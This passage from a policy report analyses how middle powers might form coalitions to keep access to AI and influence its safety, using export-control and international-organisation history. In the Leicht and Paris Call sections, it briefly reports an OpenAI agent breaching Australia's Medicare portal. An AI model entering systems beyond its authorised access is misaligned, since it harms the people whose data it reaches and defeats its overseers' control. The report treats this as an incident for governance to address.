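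IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an interpretation more sympathetic to Washington. It argued that Washington was probably not trying to cut off Europe, since the models were unavailable in the United States too. On this account, officials thought a model was unsafe, and export control was the only legal tool they had ready. This seems right about the motive, but a government planning for the next dispute has to consider what Washington can do, whatever it intended in June.

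The order was also a poor way to keep a coalition together. In the decision rule, the lead state's penalty (λ) keeps a member in the coalition only if the member can avoid the penalty by staying. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted exports of their chipmaking machines, partly at American request, but they lost the models on the same day as everyone else. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab says that such control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

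Allied governments did not act as if they were ready to leave. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, within weeks of losing access to the models, after France dropped its initial opposition.

### Three ways to keep access

Middle powers are countries with substantial economies that do not build the most advanced AI models. Most proposals for bringing them together are meant to protect their access to AI.

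Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School, wants coalition members to specialise in different parts of the supply chain and develop products together, so that leverage is spread fairly evenly and no member can coerce the rest. Liu gives the example of the light-based components used in advanced AI chips. A French company makes the base material, an Israeli company makes the wafers, and American and Swedish companies make the lasers. But companies built this chain for commercial reasons, and nothing obliges their governments to keep it open. Farrell and Newman's work on hubs also suggests that the balance would not last.

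Chatham House, a British research institute, describes four paths, one of which is aligning with one superpower. In "informed dependence", a form of this path, a country accepts that it will rely on American or Chinese AI, but negotiates an agreement that guarantees access and sets out when either side may suspend it. The country also keeps enough technical staff to be able to check the foreign systems and leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. The United Arab Emirates bargained this way, offering capital and energy in return for American models and data centres.

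An agreement of this kind might have given an ally some notice in June or exempted its hospitals. But it would not have been secure, since South Korea lost an open-ended American permission for its chip plants in China.

Chatham House treats pooling as a separate path, in which countries fund data centres together and bargain jointly with AI companies. It suggests that small groups may find this easier than the EU does, provided their members trust one another and face a common threat.

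Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan, which aims to preserve a choice of suppliers. Governments would commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories to the plan and open their tenders to one another's companies. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% would be €20 billion, twice the public money offered for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Companies could borrow against these contracts to build products that do not yet have a market. Brookings would start with systems such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where a buyer may care more about who can switch the system off than about its price.

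Members that stopped contributing would lose access to shared computing power and to the other members' tenders. That would give the group its own λ, which Pax Silica lacks. Brookings compares Airbus, which had binding orders and a company responsible for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had working groups and standards but little capital. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

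### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China. Their proposed treaty would work in stages:

1. Countries sign, but the restrictions begin only when the signatories represent at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population.

2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

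3. If a non-member continues dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, all members impose heavier penalties together. These rise from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.

4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

A country escapes the restrictions by joining and accepting inspection. The organisations hope that the United States or China will eventually join, because the other would then be almost alone.

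Only a few potential members, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, could withhold something that the great powers would struggle to replace. Even South Korea's position is weaker than it looks, because the American company Micron also makes fast memory and would profit from a Korean embargo meant to restrain the United States. Norway could withhold very little but would still have to give up many American AI services.

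The 20% thresholds do not measure this kind of power. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over a fifth of the world's economy but less than a tenth of its people, so the treaty would not take effect until India or several other large developing countries joined them. A group led by India and the bigger European economies could meet both thresholds without the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, but it would have few critical exports to withhold. The thresholds suit the import restrictions better, since they roughly measure how many customers American AI companies would lose.

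Both great powers could retaliate. China could hold up rare earth licences again. Brookings expects even its own milder plan might lead Washington to attach conditions to advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use defence ties to discourage members. Against a treaty aimed at its own AI companies, Washington could go further and withhold the American components used in ASML's machines. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling some machines to China, but the treaty would also require the Dutch to stop sales to the United States.

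In the worked example, the government valued its control at 4, received 1 in compensation, lost 3 in sales and expected to lose 2 to Chinese retaliation. It no longer fears an American penalty for leaving, so λ falls from 2 to zero. Suppose it now sees a 50% chance of losing 8 to American retaliation if it stays. That adds an expected loss of 4. Staying now brings benefits of 5 and losses of 9, so the government leaves. It would have to value the control at 8, twice as much as before, to stay. This calculation understates the threshold because it assumes no losses from restricting sales to the United States.

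A government that expects superintelligence to kill its whole population would value the control at far more than 8, so much depends on whether cabinets come to believe this and think their own embargo could prevent it. The United States and China already have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites, and those chips would keep working after an embargo began. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that timing is critical. They write that a superpower close to superintelligence might endure even complete isolation, which would leave members with the self-defence clause and a conflict with a nuclear-armed state.

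The delayed start makes the treaty easier to sign, because members don't have to restrict anything until enough others have joined. But it also gives Washington and Beijing time to offer hesitant governments a better deal. The country whose signature would bring the treaty into force could probably get the best offer.

### Money, protection and trust

Money is the most obvious problem for groups that want to build their own AI. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The EU is offering up to €10 billion in public money for its gigafactories and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings admits that its plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

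Even a well-funded project would depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories, has investment from 44 companies and organisations, but its planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

Brookings replies that middle powers don't have to match the leaders. They could stockpile processors, use smaller models, and keep freely downloadable ones, including Chinese models, as a fallback. This addresses access well but does less for safety, because a country with its own hospital software still has little influence over how American companies train their most powerful models. The treaty avoids the money problem because it only requires members to withhold things.

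American protection is harder to replace. Japan and South Korea host American troops and are close to nuclear-armed rivals, and Chatham House thinks aligning with Washington can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats. Brookings argues that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. But it advises against threatening to withhold these goods, because the United States might respond with the confrontation that the plan is meant to avoid.

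Washington can also apply pressure before a group has done anything. Brookings points out that the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a group that has nothing to do with Beijing. The economist Cristina Caffarra argues that American pressure had already led the European Commission to weaken its proposed rules on buying European cloud services. Under the weakened proposal, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European standard.

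The members' interests also differ. European governments compete over which country will host new data centres and whose company will lead. Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other with technology. Brookings therefore proposes starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra, and letting a supermajority make the main funding decisions so that no single member could block them.

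### Leicht's case against the safety movement's approach

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks that safety advocates have misjudged what middle-power governments want. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper admirably honest about what it would take to constrain the great powers from outside. But he thinks governments could not be persuaded to accept the plan, because it offers no way to back down and any member would gain a lot by defecting.

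Leicht also objects to milder attempts. He argues that European rules could influence American companies only while few politicians were paying attention, and that Washington will now retaliate against any rule that becomes a real burden. Voters in middle powers want their governments to pursue national interests, so an advocate who asks those governments to use scarce leverage on a global mission loses influence over every other issue. He adds that in the United States, such advocacy makes safety look like a foreign attempt to regulate American companies.

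He would rather see safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against criminal uses of AI, cope with lost jobs and tax revenue, and write better national strategies. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be economically suicidal, but they might do so anyway if AI damages them badly enough.

The reaction to the June order mostly supports him. American officials had withdrawn a model because they thought it was dangerous, and allied politicians complained about losing it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

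But national interest and the regulation of AI development are harder to separate than Leicht suggests. Better security at Services Australia, the kind of defence he recommends, might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. OpenAI could also have prevented the breach by controlling its agent, and Australia has an ordinary national interest in making OpenAI control it.

### What governments signed in 2026

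Canada has been the most active in forming such groups. On 14 February it signed a joint declaration on AI with Germany, and the two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In late October Canada joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which has 14 supercomputers (BetaKit, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany. The programme comes closest to the pooling that Chatham House describes, and Canada would lose useful computing access if it left.

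Canada has also suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate AI models, but it has not settled how to create one.

On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the US or Chinese government as a signatory.

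The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would build on the work of the network of AI safety institutes, which the declaration names.

They also committed to "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The Medicare breach seems to be such an incident, and OpenAI signed only two months after telling Australia about it. Australia was not among the first signatories.

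The declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint. As with Pax Silica, none of the six governments gave up any trade by signing.

The two groups may soon share more members. After ten governments signed Pax Silica's San Francisco text on 15 November, American officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within a week or so (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)).

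The Paris Call's main advantage is that American companies participate, because they have the models the governments want to test. Their participation also leaves Washington with a good deal of control over the result. If Washington issued another order like the one in June, Anthropic would have to obey it, whatever the company had promised in Paris.

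## Which institutional features help a coalition last

CoCom lasted 44 years. The seven other coalitions compared here all began in 2021 or later, so they are better evidence of how a commitment survives its first few years than of how it lasts for decades.

### Eight coalitions compared

The last column gives the results for the four signs of durability in this order: membership, legal force, behaviour, and whether the commitment has grown stronger or weaker.

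| Coalition | Commitment | Dependence on the rival | Legal form | Changes of government survived | Pressure met | Four signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Export controls | Slight, mostly market | No treaty, national laws | Many | Little from Moscow; American pipeline ban in 1982 | None left; law uneven; real controls with leaks; list cut after 1954, abolished 1994 |
| Dutch and Japanese machine controls, 2023 | Export controls | Market and input | Unpublished understanding, national licensing rules | Two Dutch, two Japanese (same party), one American | Mild Chinese mineral licensing; strong American pressure | None left; strong law; older machines still sold; rules extended |
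| Chip 4, 2022 | Supply warnings | Market, input and Korean plants in China | No published text | None known | Korean fear of Chinese retaliation | No formal exits; no law; little activity after early 2023; faded |
| Camp David group, 2023 | Missile warnings, exercises, supply chain alerts | Market and input | Joint statements, small secretariat | All three members | Little aimed at the group | None left; no law; military work continued; summits lapsed |
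| Pax Silica, 2025 | Supply chain cooperation | Varies widely | Declarations | No American change yet | Chinese complaints; American draft letter on rival groups | Grew from 7 to 26; no law; nothing costly asked; slightly more specific |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Joint testing | Hardly matters | Statement of intent | American, South Korean and others | None from China; Washington briefly blocked British access to models | None left; no law; joint tests stopped; narrower |
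| Trade and Technology Council, 2021 | Evaluation methods, export control coordination | Market and input | Joint statements | None | Trade disputes between the two sides | No meeting since April 2024; no law; some work moved elsewhere; ended |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Common evaluation, incident warnings | Hardly matters | Declaration | Too new | None yet | Six governments; no law; no results yet; too early |

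Only CoCom and the machine controls required members to give up sales, and no member has left either one. But CoCom's members had little trade to lose, and ASML's Chinese revenue roughly tripled while the Dutch rules were in force. No coalition in the table has faced heavy Chinese retaliation over an AI commitment, so the comparison can't show which features would help a coalition withstand it.

The United States belongs to seven of the eight coalitions and Japan to six, so an apparent effect of a rule or a secretariat may come from American power instead. The only coalition without the US government, the Paris Call, is a few weeks old. Observing that a group still exists is also much easier than estimating how many chips China lacks because of it.

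### How formal organisations end

Political scientists have far larger samples of formal international organisations, which have a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, having lasted 23 years on average. Nearly half of these merged into another organisation or had a successor. Only 47 of the 561, about one in twelve, ended within ten years. Two informal groups, Chip 4 and the Trade and Technology Council, became inactive within about three years. Informal groups may well fail much sooner than formal ones, though two cases are weak evidence.

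Death rates also varied by purpose. They were lowest for technical and scientific organisations and highest for security organisations, although the security result is clear only if an organisation with a successor counts as a survivor. Size offers some protection. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve far less often than minor ones, though 21 major ones have died since 1815.

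An organisation can also keep going without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, followed 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as their wealth and distance. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a zombie. About 52% were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead.

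A similar test for an export control coalition would compare what the rival can buy now with what it could buy before. The Dutch controls would pass for EUV machines, which China has never received, but would do badly for the older immersion machines, which China kept importing in large numbers. In a later policy brief, Gray adds a category for organisations whose activities have changed. That category fits the network of AI safety institutes, which still meets but now writes guidance instead of running joint tests.

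Members seldom leave formal organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, based mainly on news archives. According to the political science site Good Authority, these involved only 17% of the organisations. About nine in ten threats to withdraw were not carried out, and around half of the states that left later returned.

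States were more likely to leave if they had come to want different policies from the other members, or if their power was declining and they expected to bargain from a weaker position later. One departure seldom ends an organisation, although the loss of a founding member raises the risk. Among roughly 200 withdrawals since 1945, exits seemed to encourage further exits, but over the longer period von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that they do not usually have this effect.

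### New leaders and old promises

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether frequent changes of leader make democracies' promises less reliable. They studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001, checking whether states ended them before the agreed date after a new leader took power with support from different parts of society than the previous leader. Such changes were associated with early endings in non-democracies but made no difference in democracies.

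Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, report similar results for UN General Assembly votes and economic sanctions. In trade policy, however, democracies also tended to change course when a leader with different supporters took over.

Chip controls fall somewhere between sanctions and trade policy. Like sanctions, they withhold goods for security reasons, but the firms that lose sales lobby against them as they would against a bad trade deal. The Dutch record looks more like the sanctions result, since Dick Schoof's coalition extended the controls even though it depended on quite different voters from Mark Rutte's. American policy looks more like trade policy, since the US government let Nvidia sell the H20 to China within seven months of Donald Trump's return to office.

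### What carries over to informal groups

None of the eight coalitions has a treaty, so none would appear in the data on formal organisations. They differ most from those organisations in how members leave. A state normally has to give notice before leaving a treaty organisation, and most organisations then make it wait six months to a year, during which the other members can bargain with it. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and withdrew the announcement before the waiting period ended.

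An informal coalition gives no formal warning that it is ending. Ministers stop scheduling meetings, and nobody can say exactly when the group ended. Only 22% of the formal organisations that ended faded away like this. The share is almost certainly higher among informal groups, so their low number of announced departures does not show that they last.

Formal status may also offer some protection against members leaving. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. It belongs to about 90 formal organisations, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of these were on the list. They suggest that American officials may have fought to keep their seats in organisations where they have a formal say.

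A declaration without staff or a budget can last because it costs nothing to keep. Gray therefore thinks researchers need criteria other than longevity to judge agreements that exist only on paper. Pax Silica's texts could remain in effect for decades without changing what anyone does.

The finding about democratic leaders probably carries over best to AI safety coalitions, because it concerns how governments treat their predecessors' promises rather than how a particular organisation works. But a leader who ends an alliance early does so publicly and has to defend it, while one who stops acting on an informal promise may never have to explain why.

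### Rules in national law

A licensing rule stays in force until someone repeals it, and Schoof's government never repealed the Dutch one. National rules can also outlive the coalition. CoCom's members, for example, kept many of their restrictions after abolishing the committee. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which suggests that members mind strictness less than one might expect.

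Law may only reflect commitment rather than create it, because governments that already intend to keep a control are the most willing to write it into law. Japan also followed CoCom's lists for decades on doubtful legal authority. The Schoof government is useful evidence on this question because it kept and extended a rule it had not chosen.

But officials can weaken a rule by licensing most of what it covers, as the Dutch presumably did with ASML's 1980i machine. A law requiring ministries to publish how many licences they grant and refuse each year would make this visible.

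The type of law also matters. A minister can repeal a regulation alone, but repealing a statute takes a vote in parliament. The US Commerce Department needed only a two-page notice to end the Korean chip plants' open-ended permission. Of the features considered here, national law has the best record of keeping a costly control in place, though it does much less to make officials apply the control strictly.

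### A permanent staff

Gray thinks organisations become zombies when they can't attract good staff or don't let them act. She scores the autonomy of each secretariat from 0 to 5, with 5 for one that makes the main decisions. She measures how attractive the jobs are by the extra hardship pay American diplomats receive in the same city, which ranges from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown.

Both measures help predict which organisations are alive. When Gray looks at each kind of failure separately, organisations with little autonomy are more likely to be dead, and those in unattractive cities are more likely to be zombies. Autonomy may partly result from success, because governments give more freedom to staff who are already doing well. Hardship pay could also reflect problems across a whole region, although the results changed little when Gray allowed for regional differences.

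The commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube show how a strong staff can help an organisation last. They were two of only three European regional organisations to survive the First World War. They had their own vessels, kept the rivers navigable and issued binding regulations, and the Danube commission also collected dues from ships. After the war the victors kept the commissions but changed their membership, probably because nobody else could easily have done the work.

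No AI coalition has anything similar. The Camp David secretariat consists of a few diplomats on loan. The AI safety institutes come closer, because each has technical staff who kept working through changes of government. Their joint tests still stopped, however. Staff seem to help a group stay active more than they help it stick to its original purpose.

Some kinds of cooperation need little staff. Once governments agree on which settings to report with a test score, each has its own reason to comply, because otherwise nobody can compare its results. Export controls are harder because members are tempted to cheat. A secretariat would help most by doing what members can't do alone, such as comparing one member's refused licences with another's sales. The most recent example among the eight cases is CoCom, whose members reviewed one another's exceptions every week.

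### Few members or many

An export control coalition needs the important suppliers and few other members. Adding Kazakhstan, for example, would not help keep lithography machines out of China. Yet among the 561 formal organisations, those with more members were less likely to end, and those that survived the First World War had on average twice as many members as those that didn't. This is partly because successful organisations attract members, but small size is also a weakness for export control groups.

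Suppose a control works only if three suppliers all keep it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so through the next round of elections. The chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73%. With six suppliers, it falls to about 53%. But a testing network can work with only some of its members. If ten institutes each have a 70% chance of staying active, and four are enough to run a joint test, the network has about a 99% chance of surviving.

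These figures assume that members decide independently. If several institutes depend on the same American companies for access to models, one order from Washington could stop them all, so 99% is too optimistic for the real network. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how much the network's size helped it outlast the bilateral Trade and Technology Council.

An irreplaceable member also has more bargaining power. Washington has trouble threatening to expel Kazakhstan because it wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and the Dutch can resist American demands partly because no other country has a company like ASML. Having few, irreplaceable members therefore makes export controls effective without making them durable. It would be sensible to keep export control groups small and to put testing and incident reporting in separate, larger groups that can continue if the controls collapse.

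### Compensation for losses

The case for compensation is strong in theory. In the worked example, a new government that feared Chinese AI less than its predecessor would keep its export control if partners promised to cover a quarter of the cost of any retaliation. On average, this promise would cost the partners as much as paying the government directly. They face a 40% chance of having to pay 1.25, an average of 0.5, and a direct payment of 0.5 a year would also have kept the government in the coalition. The promise saves them money only if it makes retaliation less likely. Its political advantage is that the money arrives when ministers are under the most pressure.

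There is little practical evidence on whether compensating members helps a coalition last. CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, outlasted American aid to Western Europe, so compensation isn't essential when members have little to lose. Taiwan set up its $200 million fund for Lithuania only after China had begun retaliating, and no AI coalition has a comparable fund.

Any such fund would have to decide which losses to cover. Beijing rarely admits to retaliation, and China's cuts in mineral exports to Japan followed a remark about Taiwan that had nothing to do with chips. Partners might reasonably refuse to cover losses from that dispute, and a government that expects them to pay might take less care to avoid such disputes. The fund could instead pay whenever shipments of a listed mineral fell below a set level, whatever the reason, but it would then also cover losses from political disputes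 unrelated to chips and from ordinary accidents.

Shared stockpiles avoid much of the problem because a factory that has run out of yttrium needs yttrium more than money, and nobody has to prove why the shipments stopped. But they only protect members that depend on a rival for inputs, so they would not help a firm like ASML if it lost its Chinese customers.

### Restraint by the lead state

Partners want the lead state to accept the burdens it asks of them and to leave their permissions unchanged. There is some reason to doubt that it will. Between 1816 and 1944, states failed to act as promised in about a quarter of the cases in which they were called on to honor an alliance. Major powers were more likely to fail, probably because breaking a promise harms them less.

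The chip controls suggest that the lead state's own restraint matters less for keeping old commitments than for securing new ones. The Dutch and Japanese kept their controls even after Washington began licensing better chips for China. But Japan has not adopted the servicing ban that Washington wanted, and Dutch ministers point to the American chip sales when they resist the MATCH Act. A minister can keep an existing control mostly by doing nothing, but tightening it requires persuading a cabinet to accept new losses, which is easier if the lead state is accepting losses too.

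Controls weaken unless members keep extending them, so restraint probably matters more than the survival record suggests, and a lack of it may not do visible damage for several years.

### Naming the goods but not the country

Being vague about which country an agreement targets helps protect members from retaliation, as with Pax Silica, but being vague about which goods it covers as well makes cheating hard to detect. The Dutch and Japanese export rules avoid much of this trade-off because they don't name a target country but describe the goods exactly, so partners can check which machines need a licence.

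Coalition members can't see which export licences one another's officials grant. Publishing these decisions by destination would risk retaliation from China, because almost all the refusals would be for exports there. Members could instead exchange the details privately and publish only worldwide totals. A leak would be embarrassing, and companies might worry about foreign competitors learning who their customers are, but CoCom's members handled similar licence requests for decades.

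Compensation would make it harder for governments to stay vague about China. A government that claims money for Chinese retaliation has to say that China retaliated, and may also have to admit that its neutral-sounding rule was aimed at China. This is another argument for stockpiles, which a government can justify as protection against any shortage.

### Threats that work now and cost later

The threat of extraterritorial enforcement has led governments to tighten export controls quickly. The Dutch introduced their own licence requirement for two older ASML machines within a year of Washington restricting them. Japan gave its export controls a proper legal basis in 1987 while Congress was debating sanctions on Toshiba. A government under this kind of threat may adopt a control even if it sees little value in it.

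The harm from threats comes later. European governments ordered their firms to disobey the pipeline ban in 1982, and the EU is discussing a similar response to the MATCH Act. Partners can also look for suppliers that Washington doesn't control. In an invented example, a new threat raises the penalty for leaving (λ) by 1 at once, while resentment and substitution reduce the left side of the decision rule by 0.25 each year. The threat then helps hold the coalition together for four years and harms it from the fifth. A president who serves a single term would see only the benefit, so elected governments may use threats more than is good for a coalition.

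Threats probably do less harm when a partner can escape them by cooperating. The December 2024 exemption for Dutch and Japanese machines, which South Korea did not receive, gave partners a visible reason to have their own rules. But an exemption gives them little incentive if they expect to lose it. The Korean chip plants' open-ended permission, for example, lasted just over two years. A notice period like those in treaty organisations would at least have given Seoul time to bargain before Washington announced that the permission would end.
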